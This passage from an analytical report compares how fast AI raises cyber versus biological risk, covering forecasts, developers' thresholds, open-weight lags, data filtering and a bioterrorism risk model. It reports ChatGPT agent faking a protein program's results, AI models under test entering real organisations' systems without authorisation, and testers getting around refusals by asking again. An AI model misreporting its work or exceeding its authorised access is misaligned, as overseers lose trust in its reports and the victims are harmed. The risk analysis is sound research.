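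Cyber forecasts have also been too slow, though apparently by less than the virology forecast, which was off by at least five years. Between November 2025 and February 2026, AISI cut its estimate of the doubling time for cyber tasks from eight months to 4.7. At the faster rate, models make the progress previously expected in a year in about seven months, so the earlier estimate was off by about five months per year. Newer models then improved faster than both rates, so the full error was larger.

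The comparison is unfair to the biosecurity experts. AISI was extending a trend in its own recent results, and its Trends Report had called eight months an upper bound, which allowed for faster progress. The biosecurity experts had to guess when models would pass a test without having seen any results from it. A fair comparison would need a similar guess made in 2024 by a group of cyber experts, such as when a model would first break into a hardened browser by itself, but nobody appears to have published such a forecast.

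Forecasters who underestimated how well models would do on tests have not necessarily underestimated harm, because they can also overestimate how much models will help people. The panel that made forecasts for the Active Site trial, for example, expected AI to more than double novices' success rate, but AI did not raise it at all. The two errors partly cancel out in a forecast of harm.

In cyber, too, a capability has appeared without the event that forecasters expected to follow. State of AI's *When Does an AI Attack Become a Diplomatic Incident?* reviews a prediction that an AI-driven cyberattack would lead to the first emergency debate on AI security at NATO or the UN. Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its model to carry out 80 to 90% of an operation, but at the time of the review no such debate had taken place. Whether one takes place is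 a poor measure of harm, because diplomats might ignore a serious attack or debate a minor one.

The AI breaches of 2026 may change forecasters' minds. Pazzanese reports that AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google breached hundreds of corporate and government systems during the year. Most of the breaches were disclosed after the institute's survey closed on June 10, so its forecasters could not take them into account. One of the main doubts about the test results had been whether AI could get into real organisations' systems. The breaches are evidence that it can, though many may have done little damage.

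Forecasters also lack a good account of how AI's cyber abilities might cause harm. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* points out that few published models explain this, and tries to supply one for worms, self-spreading programs like those that destroyed data around the world in 2017. Without such a model, a forecaster who learns that Astra can exploit twice as many flaws as its predecessor has no principled way to decide whether to expect the same damage, twice as much or ten times as much.

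Cyber forecasters should find out sooner than biological forecasters when they are wrong, because the FBI publishes loss figures every year that they can check their forecasts against. Large epidemics are so rare that a year without one is almost equally likely under either biological estimate. The probability is 99.7% if the annual risk is 0.3% and 98.5% if it is 1.5%. It would take about 57 years without a large epidemic to double the odds in favour of the lower estimate.

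## Whether developers' thresholds can be compared across domains

OpenAI's models reached High in biology before they did in cyber, but reached Critical first in cyber. This order shows which danger is closest only if the thresholds represent similar levels of danger in each domain. OpenAI's general definitions give some reason to think they do. Its framework uses one definition of severe harm throughout. In every domain, High means that a model significantly increases an existing risk of such harm, and Critical means that it creates a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent". But the specific thresholds differ a great deal between domains.

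### OpenAI's definitions, clause by clause

| | Biology, High | Cyber, High | Biology, Critical | Cyber, Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who gains the ability? | A novice | Nobody in particular | An expert, or a model working without people | A model working without people |
| Compared with what? | Unlimited use of the tools of 2021 | Existing bottlenecks | No stated baseline | No stated baseline |
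| To do what? | Create a known biological or chemical threat | Automate attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws | Develop a highly dangerous new threat, or make a regulated or new one from start to finish | Exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or attack hardened targets in new ways |
| With what result? | More frequent terrorist attacks of known kinds | A larger volume of existing kinds of cyberattack | Possibly millions of deaths | Catastrophe from attacks on military, industrial or OpenAI systems |

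To decide whether a model is High in biology, OpenAI has to estimate what a novice could do with it and compare that with what the same novice could have done in 2021. A model could contain a great deal of biological knowledge and still stay below the threshold because novices can't use it. In cyber, a model can reach High without helping novices if it removes something that limits the number of attacks, such as the shortage of skilled hackers.

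OpenAI's biological threshold doesn't specify how many novices must succeed. A model that enabled one novice in 10,000 to create a threat would arguably meet it, as would a far more dangerous model that enabled most of them. The threshold also covers only the creation of a threat, whereas an automated cyberattack includes reaching the target. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold requires help to "create/obtain and deploy" a weapon, so a model that helped novices make a pathogen but not spread it could meet OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's.

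If the cyber standard of automating a whole operation also applied to biology, cyber would probably come first. That standard would be close to one of OpenAI's conditions for Critical in biology. In July 2025, ChatGPT agent was far from automating either kind of work. OpenAI found that the agent couldn't complete an attack on a small simulated retailer's network, even with hints. When SecureBio asked it to use a protein-design program, it failed to install the program, wrote substitute code and presented the output as the real program's results. Models have since completed whole simulated cyberattacks, but there is no comparable public result in biology.

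A model would meet the biological standard, applied to cyber, if it let a novice carry out a known kind of severe attack that they couldn't have managed in 2021. The cyber tests in OpenAI's reports can't show whether a model does this, because they measure models working alone.

### Why biology depends on rule-out decisions

OpenAI can have a model attack a browser on an isolated computer and see whether the attack works. The equivalent biological test would have a novice try to make a dangerous pathogen with the model's help, creating the danger the threshold is supposed to prevent. Developers use safer substitutes, such as exam questions and work with harmless organisms. In one of the tests OpenAI introduced for Astra, the model predicts how readily existing coronaviruses enter animal cells, and the data come from altered viruses that can't reproduce. OpenAI acknowledges that this prediction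 task is less relevant to a real threat than the design problem it represents. Even a perfect score would leave the company unsure how much the model could help someone build a weapon.

In cyber, OpenAI resolved much of its uncertainty about Astra's Critical rating in less than four weeks, partly by having the model attack a real browser and operating system. OpenAI still had to rely on some inference, because the threshold refers to "many" hardened systems and its experts had tested two.

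OpenAI gave its first High ratings in biology and cyber because it could not rule out that the models had reached the threshold, but the evidence differed between the two domains. In biology, ChatGPT agent scored below the median expert at troubleshooting published laboratory methods and did no better than earlier models on virology questions. The experts who tried it said some of its mistakes could set a semi-experienced user back by months. OpenAI took precautions anyway, because small improvements might together have carried its models over the threshold.

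In cyber, OpenAI gave a High rating only after a model had passed every test. The company studied past cyberattacks that caused severe harm and concluded that each required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass tests of all three, which OpenAI considered "necessary but not sufficient" for High. Its predecessor had fallen short on consistency, scoring 87% on that benchmark compared with 90% for GPT-5.3-Codex, a difference of about one challenge out of 34.

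If OpenAI had required a pass on every test in biology too, even Astra would not have qualified as High in September 2026, and cyber would have reached High first. Astra scored 45% on the test of published methods, with refusals counted as correct, below the 54% pass mark. This comparison is rough because the biological test may be harder to pass and OpenAI also considers other evidence, but it shows that the order of the High ratings depended on how much evidence the company required.

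The biological rating could also have come earlier. *ChatGPT Agent*, a commentary from AI Lab Watch, a site that monitors AI companies' safety practices, points out that the model performed much like o3, which OpenAI had released in April 2025 without a High rating. The commentary says OpenAI never explained why it thought o3 gave novices no meaningful help.

### How uncertainty can change the order

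Uncertainty alone can make one domain appear to be ahead. In an invented example, a developer's models start at zero in both biology and cyber, and their true ability rises by 2.5 points a month towards a threshold of 60. The developer's estimates of ability could be wrong by up to 20 points in biology and 5 points in cyber. Under a rule-out policy, it declares that a model has reached the threshold as soon as the top of the estimated range reaches 60. For an uncertainty of u points, this happens in month

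t = (60 − u) / 2.5

A developer that waited for proof would instead make the declaration when the bottom of the range reached 60.

| | Biology | Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-out declaration | Month 16 | Month 22 |
| True ability reaches the threshold | Month 24 | Month 24 |
| Declaration after proof | Month 32 | Month 26 |

The developer declares biology six months before cyber under the rule-out policy, but six months after cyber if it waits for proof, even though the true abilities are always equal. A rule-out policy can even reverse the true order. If cyber ability were five months ahead, it would truly cross the threshold in month 19 and the developer would declare it in month 17, still a month after declaring biology.

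Better tests can also change the date of a declaration, even if the models stay the same. If a laboratory trial cut the biological uncertainty from 20 points to 10, the developer would wait until month 20 to make its biological declaration.

OpenAI's High ratings fit this pattern, but the company hasn't published the ranges that would show how much of the seven-month gap came from uncertainty. Its Critical ratings fit less well. Greater uncertainty should have brought the biological rating forward, yet OpenAI ruled out Critical ability in biology after Astra fell short on four provisional tests. This suggests that cyber reached Critical first because it really is ahead, at least as OpenAI defines the levels, but it doesn't show that biology is far behind. Anthropic judged Mythos 5 to be below CB-2, but thought it might already be able to replace world-class human experts in a few areas.

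### Precaution and its cost

Precaution makes sense when a mistake could be irreversible. If unnecessary safeguards do an amount of harm C, and failing to protect against a dangerous model does an amount L, a simple rule is to add safeguards when the probability that the model is dangerous exceeds C/L. Suppose a missed danger does 1,000 times as much harm as unnecessary safeguards in biology, but only 20 times as much in cyber. Safeguards would then be justified above a 0.1% chance of danger in biology and a 5% chance in cyber. A developer could therefore sensibly declare the biology threshold crossed first, even if it thought its model was more likely to have crossed the cyber threshold.

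Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, said it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release ChatGPT agent without strong safeguards, according to Fortune. NTI's *Risky Business* praises OpenAI for rating the model High without definitive evidence and recommends that other developers do the same. OpenAI had prepared for the decision. In June 2025, it noted that people still needed access to laboratories and sensitive materials, but that these barriers were "not absolute".

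A precautionary rating combines a judgement about what a model can do with a judgement about how bad a mistake would be. Outsiders can't separate the two, so the rating is poor evidence about which capability came first. Company leaders can also make such a rating sound more certain than it is, as Altman did when he said that GPT-5.3-Codex "hits" the High level (quoted by Fortune). OpenAI could keep its cautious policy and still publish its best estimate of the model's ability, with a range.

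### How precise the thresholds are

Outside reviewers have found developers' thresholds too vague to support precise comparisons. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) graded 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. The reviewers want companies to state that limit as a probability and a severity, but found that many thresholds relied on subjective words such as "severe" or "acceptable".

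OpenAI defines severe harm in deaths and dollars, so that criticism only partly applies to it. But the company doesn't say how likely such harm must be before a model counts as High. One domain's threshold could correspond to a 1% annual chance of severe harm and another's to 0.01%, and readers couldn't tell from the framework that they differ.

The grades reflect whether a framework contained a commitment more than how good the commitment was, and they involve judgement. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But a framework that combined the best practices of all 12 companies would score only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk, so the lack of precision isn't due to a few careless companies.

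The AI Lab Watch commentary makes a related criticism of ChatGPT agent's tests, saying it is very unclear which results would have worried OpenAI. The company has since published more of its pass marks, but some differ between its reports. In June 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), a report on a model for biological research, gave pass marks of 50% on a protein test and 80% on a DNA design test. Three months later, OpenAI's report on Astra gave 30% for the same protein test and 90% for the DNA design test. The difference didn't affect Astra's rating, because the model scored 0% and 11%, but a stronger model's rating could depend on which marks the company used.

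Which humans a model is compared with can matter as much. On OpenAI's 60-question test of tacit knowledge, a strong individual expert would score 63%, while the most common answers from a group of experts score 80%. Every model that OpenAI tested in July 2025 scored above 63%, but none exceeded 80%, which OpenAI uses as its pass mark.

Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly (63%) and passed only because OpenAI counted another 16 refusals and partial answers as successes, which raised its score to 90%. Astra was right on 38 of the other 44 questions (86%), so it would probably have passed if it hadn't refused any, unless the questions it refused were much harder.

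### What would make the thresholds comparable

To make their thresholds comparable across domains, developers would first need to agree on a level of severity, such as an event that kills at least 1,000 people, and then on a probability of causing it. They could set a separate standard for financial damage to avoid converting deaths into dollars. The same level of severity would have to apply to chemical and nuclear weapons, whether or not developers expected a model to reach it.

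Comparing thresholds across domains would also require assuming the same attacker in each, such as a team of five science graduates with $100,000, six months and no experience with weapons or hacking. But using only this attacker would be misleading, because the world has many experienced hackers and very few experienced makers of biological weapons. A second comparison, using the most capable existing groups in each domain, would show where AI adds most to present dangers.

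Finally, researchers would have to run randomised uplift trials in every domain. In cyber, participants could attack a simulated network. In biology and chemistry, they could work with harmless organisms and compounds that require similar skills. A nuclear trial could cover only parts of the task, such as planning, and some of it would have to be secret. Amazon's trial, which tested planning for the four CBRN types, is the closest existing example, but it left out cyber and all practical work.

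Even with good trials, ranking the domains would require choosing between relative and absolute increases in success rates. Suppose AI raises novices' success rate from 2% to 6% in biology and from 10% to 30% in cyber. The rate triples in both domains, but it rises by four percentage points in biology and 20 in cyber. The percentage-point increase and the number of people who try matter more than the ratio for predicting how many more attacks will succeed.

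## Whether dangerous capability becomes mass harm at the same speed in each domain

Dangerous capability probably turns into harm fastest in cyber, where attackers can skip the purchases and laboratory work that biological and chemical weapons require. But most cyberattacks kill nobody, and even the costliest so far have fallen well short of the catastrophes that developers worry about most. The first mass deaths could therefore come from another domain, even if cyber causes harm earlier.

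### When attackers get capable models

The safeguards on a closed model lose much of their value once an open-weight model has similar abilities. In hacking, open-weight models trail the best closed ones by roughly half a year. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a lag of four to seven months, based on two kinds of test. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on short tasks as closed models from February, but on simulated networks it only matched one from November 2025. Safeguards barely slowed the testers. When another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused a task, they asked again. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page that tracks the gap, the lag in cyber was six to seven months in October.

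Open-weight models trail closed models by less in general ability than in hacking, with Epoch AI finding an average general lag of four months since January 2026. The Decoder suggests that the difference, in the case of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, may come from its training data. A US official has accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of an Anthropic model. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so those outputs would have contained little about hacking. If this hypothesis is right, safeguards on closed models also slow the spread of hacking skill to open ones.

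The lag also depends on how reliable a model has to be. AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, tested K3 in July. K3 completed The Last Ones, the simulated company network, in 1 of 10 attempts (CAISI 2026), compared with six or seven out of ten for the best closed models. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) attributes the remaining gap more to reliability over long operations than to basic knowledge. An attacker can make up for some unreliability by trying again. At K3's success rate, ten independent attempts would give a 65% chance of at least one success, although on a real network each failure could alert the defenders.

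If a lag of four to seven months also applies to GPT-6 Astra, open-weight models will match its hacking ability between January and April 2027. This estimate is rough because AISI warns that its result can't be used to predict whether open-weight developers will reproduce the large jumps that closed models made in 2026.

The evidence on biology is thinner. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* puts the lead of closed models at around four months, the same as Epoch AI's general figure, so it may not be specific to biology. The paper's main finding comes from asking 52 models dangerous biology questions that they should have refused to answer. The most cautious closed model refused almost all of them, while the best open-weight model refused fewer than half. Nobody appears to have published a separate lag for chemistry.

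A capable open-weight model can also change how developers judge later models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* rates Beam's biological risk as limited, partly because people in an uplift trial did no better with Beam than with a comparable open model. This comparison fairly measures what one release adds, but if every developer reasons this way, a series of small improvements could greatly increase risk without any single model appearing to contribute much.

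### Removing dangerous training data

A developer that publishes a model's weights can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. Moonshot did this for hacking with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that Moonshot had noticed its models getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws as it trained them further. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

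Moonshot then measured the effect using tasks based on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model solved 81%. Its predecessor, K3, had solved 33.3%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

Filtering therefore cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement since K3. If that improvement had come at a steady pace over the 14 weeks between the two releases, filtering would have set the model back by a little over two weeks. Filtering looks more effective when measured by the failure rate, which doubled from 9.5% to 19%. But an attacker could use a different model. Moonshot reports that DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which is also open-weight, scored 85.7% on the same test.

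Moonshot argues that releasing K3.1 Pro doesn't advance the most dangerous abilities available, because the model remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. It also says that open models help defenders, such as teams checking old code that seldom gets a security review. The point about defenders is a good one, but the comparison with closed models leaves out their monitoring and filters. An attacker may get more practical help from a slightly weaker model without those safeguards.

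Filtering seems to work much better in biology. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) compared models trained with and without documents related to biological threats. Filtering reduced the models' accuracy on one type of question about such threats to random guessing, with little effect on their general knowledge. It was also unusually effective against attackers who try to restore the knowledge by training the model further.

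This contrast probably arises because hacking uses the same skills as ordinary programming, which no developer wants to remove, whereas much dangerous biological knowledge is in specialised documents that a developer can leave out of the training data. But the two experiments are not directly comparable, because Moonshot tested whether a very large model could complete an attack, while *Deep Ignorance* tested what much smaller models knew. A filtered model might still reason well about a dangerous paper that a user gave it or that it found online. Filtering could delay biological attackers more than hackers, but only if every developer of a leading open-weight model does it.

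### Patches, vaccines and controls on purchases

Software is easier to protect than people because a developer can fix a flaw and send the repair to every user within hours, but many users are slow to install it. The WannaCry worm, which spread around the world in May 2017, exploited a flaw that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier. It still disrupted at least 80 of the 236 hospital and health trusts in England.

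AI makes delays in getting software fixes to users more dangerous. A published fix shows which part of a program was faulty, so an attacker can use it to attack people who haven't installed it. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, turned Firefox fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each.

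Suppose that half of the remaining vulnerable computers install a fix every 14 days. The share still vulnerable after t days is

V(t) = 2^(−t/14)

If attackers need 30 days to turn the fix into an attack, 23% of the computers are still vulnerable when they finish. If AI reduces that to one day, 95% are still vulnerable. Defenders could offset this by installing fixes faster, but a hospital may be unable to restart its equipment whenever an update arrives, and some old devices no longer receive updates.

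Defenders can also use AI to find flaws before attackers do. Anthropic's own search under Project Glasswing, its programme for selected defenders, found 10,000 critical flaws in a month, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). OpenAI has a similar programme called Daybreak. Somebody must then write and test a fix for each flaw. If each fix took an engineer two days, a month's discoveries would require about 80 years of work. AI can help to write fixes too, and a flaw is gone for good once everyone has repaired it. Over several years the advantage could therefore move to defenders, at least for software that somebody still maintains. The worst period is likely to come before that, when attackers have capable models and defenders are still working through the backlog.

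Medical defences take longer. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and regulators first authorised a fully tested vaccine that December. International health organisations now aim to develop vaccines within 100 days of identifying a new threat. But an outbreak that doubled every week would grow about 20,000-fold in that time, and manufacturers would then have to produce billions of doses. Masks and other protective equipment can work against an unidentified pathogen, but hospitals need them in stock when the outbreak begins.

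DNA order screening and controls on chemical precursors work before an attacker has a weapon. Unlike safeguards built into AI models, they still work when the attacker uses an open-weight model. They also don't require the eventual victims to do anything. A hacker doesn't need to buy anything comparable, except perhaps computing time.

But DNA screening is incomplete. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, considers obtaining materials easier than either choosing a virus that would spread or making it in a laboratory, partly because some companies don't screen orders at all.

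Chemical defence relies even more heavily on preventing an attack, because a nerve agent can kill within minutes, leaving little time for treatment, but doctors don't have to contain an outbreak.

### Attacks that have already happened

AI has already contributed to cyberattacks. The best-documented early case is the Chinese state-sponsored espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The hackers directed Claude at about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and got into a small number of them. Claude did most of the work, while people made a few key decisions in each operation. It made mistakes, such as reporting passwords that didn't work, but the campaign was still strong evidence that AI could do much of a hacking team's work. The known harm was stolen information, which is far less serious than a disaster.

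Criminals have used AI for less sophisticated attacks. In February 2026, Amazon's security researchers reported that a Russian-speaking attacker with limited skills had used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries within about five weeks. The attacker relied on weak passwords and exposed login pages, and tended to move on when a target was well defended. This fits the test results on hardened targets and suggests that AI first helps criminals attack more victims rather than better-defended ones. During 2026, AI models under test also entered real organisations' systems without authorisation.

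No publicly confirmed biological or chemical attack has involved a weapon that AI helped someone make. The closest cases are five possible biological attempts that Anthropic says it disrupted, which involved requests for help rather than finished weapons. Terrorists have used chatbots for conventional attacks. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an Indian charge sheet that reportedly says the main suspect in a November 2025 bombing in Delhi consulted ChatGPT and YouTube about explosives.

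The difference between the domains is informative but easy to exaggerate. Cyberattacks were common before AI, so we would expect attackers to use it there first even if it helped only slightly. Biological attacks were extremely rare, so a few years without one would be likely even if AI had greatly increased the danger. Detection also differs. Anthropic found the espionage campaign because the hackers used its own service, and it could not have seen them use an open-weight model.

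### How deadly a cyberattack could be

Cyberattacks are frequent but seldom lethal, so a sceptic could accept everything above and still rank biology first for mass harm. Evidence from hospitals supports this objection. In *Hacked to Pieces?* (2023), McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay studied US hospitals hit by ransomware, which locks an organisation's computers until it pays. They estimated that the attacks killed 42 to 67 patients covered by Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, from 2016 to 2021. The total for all patients would be higher, but the deaths were spread over many attacks and six years.

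Ransomware might cause more deaths per hospital if attackers hit many hospitals at once. When it disables one hospital, ambulances can take patients to another nearby, but this would not work if every hospital in the region lost its systems on the same day. AI could make simultaneous attacks easier by doing work that once required a skilled person for each target. No one has observed an attack on that scale, so the size of the effect is unknown.

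Cyberattacks on power grids have so far caused brief outages. In December 2015 hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for up to six hours, with no reported deaths. A longer outage could be far more serious. After a winter storm in February 2021 left millions of Texans without power, some of them for days, state officials attributed 246 deaths to the storm. A cyberattack that killed as many people would exceed California's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, but would fall well short of the thousands in OpenAI's definition.

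Many small towns have poorly defended water systems, but the recorded damage from attacks is minor. In January 2024, hackers made a water tank overflow in Muleshoe, Texas. Poisoning a city's supply would be much harder than entering one control system, because staff test the water and can operate equipment by hand. An attack that stopped the supply for weeks is easier to imagine, and would leave hospitals and firefighters without water.

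Cyber has a much stronger claim if financial losses count. The US government estimated that NotPetya, a destructive program that spread from Ukraine in 2017, cost about $10 billion. It was probably the costliest single cyberattack so far, but that is only a tenth of the $100 billion some experts use as an example of catastrophe. Larger losses are plausible. In *Business Blackout* (2015), the insurance market Lloyd's of London and researchers at Cambridge imagined an attack on US generators that left 93 million people without power. They estimated the damage to the economy at $243 billion, and at more than $1 trillion in the most extreme version. In a later Lloyd's scenario, hackers disrupt the world's payment systems and cause $3.5 trillion in losses over five years.

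These are stress tests for insurers, who study events that may never happen. Attackers may also have reasons to avoid causing so much damage. A criminal gang wants its victims to be able to pay, and a government has to fear retaliation. AI does more to increase hackers' abilities than to remove these reasons for restraint. The most plausible route to a catastrophic cyberattack may therefore be a war, or a self-spreading program that does more damage than its creators intended, as NotPetya appears to have done.

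### GovAI's model of bioterrorism

Biology has the opposite problem, because an attack could kill millions but very few people are likely to attempt one. Righetti, a researcher at GovAI, built a model to estimate how much AI would raise the risk. It covers only individuals and groups of up to five people who make a known virus in order to start an epidemic, which he defines as more than 10,000 deaths. The model multiplies six quantities:

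Expected deaths per year = A × L × O × R × E × D

- A is the number of people with a given education and enough money for the equipment.
- L is the share of them who could make the virus in a laboratory.
- O is the share of those who would also succeed outside a trial, where they must get materials, avoid the police and release the virus.
- R is the share who would try in a given year.
- E is the chance that a release grows into an epidemic.
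- D is the number of deaths if it does.

Righetti compares a baseline with a future in which an AI system passes two tests. The system must enable an extra 10% of science graduates to make an influenza virus in a laboratory trial, and help them write attack plans that satisfy a panel of experts. Where AI changes a number, the table shows the values before and after.

| | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Others |
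|---|---|---|---|
| People (A) | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the virus (L) | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Would succeed outside a trial (O) | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Would try each year, per million (R) | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Release becomes an epidemic (E) | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| **Annual chance of an epidemic** | **0.12% → 0.24%** | **0.04% → 0.87%** | **0.01% → 0.26%** |

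The last row is the product of the rows above it. Its totals, 0.17% and 1.4%, are close to the 0.15% and 1.0% that Righetti gets from simulations using a range of values for each quantity. (His summary table labels O as the share who would be caught or stopped, but his formula multiplies by a success rate, and treating the figures as success rates gives totals closer to his.) With about 2.5 million deaths in a typical epidemic, he estimates that expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. If AI also helped people identify viruses likely to cause a pandemic, the figure would be 50,000.

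Without AI, biology PhDs account for about 70% of the risk in this calculation, even though they are a tiny part of the population. With AI, they account for less than a fifth, and science graduates for more than 60%. The risk therefore depends heavily on whether models can help novices in the laboratory. Active Site's trial produced no evidence that mid-2025 models met Righetti's ten-point condition.

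The estimates are low because few people want to cause mass casualties. If Righetti's rates applied to everyone in each group, about three people a year worldwide would make a serious attempt without AI. CSIS points out that guns and bombs accounted for over 80% of terrorist attacks in the past decade, and that most terrorist groups have supporters they don't want to infect. The main exceptions are cults and individuals who want society to collapse. R is one of the least certain numbers in the model, because governments may have relevant intelligence that they don't publish.

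Many of those who try would also give up early. Righetti estimates that of the people willing to spend a month on such a project, 32% would continue for three months and only 8% for a year. An AI system that helped only the most patient attackers would therefore add little to the total risk. To add much, it would have to make success possible within a few months.

An accident at Anthropic shows how hard it is to learn about such rare people. Between May 2025 and April 2026, the company's biological filters were not running for roughly 50,000 contractors, who exchanged about 133 million messages with its models, The Next Web reports. A later review found no clearly concerning misuse. At Righetti's rate for science graduates, we would expect 50,000 people to include about 0.0015 attackers a year, so the review would almost certainly have found none even if the models were dangerous. The larger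 worry, which Anthropic acknowledges, is that someone who wanted unfiltered access could probably have got a job with one of the contracting firms.

Righetti's estimates are very uncertain. His 90% range for the annual risk with AI runs from 0.15% to 13%, a far larger spread than the sevenfold increase he attributes to AI. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed his model gave somewhat lower median estimates, rising from 0.1% to 0.6% with AI. Their rough agreement with him is limited support because they were responding to his model. He also based some of his inputs on the Forecasting Research Institute's biological survey, so the similar increase in that survey isn't independent support. The total biological risk could be higher than any of these figures, since the model leaves out governments, larger groups such as Aum Shinrikyo and diseases that don't spread between people.

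Even if AI met both of Righetti's conditions tomorrow, a biological disaster might not follow for a long time. If the annual chance of an epidemic stayed at 1%, the chance of at least one would reach 50% after 69 years. That would take about five years at the top of his range and about 460 at the bottom. Meanwhile, reported losses from cybercrime are already about $21 billion a year.
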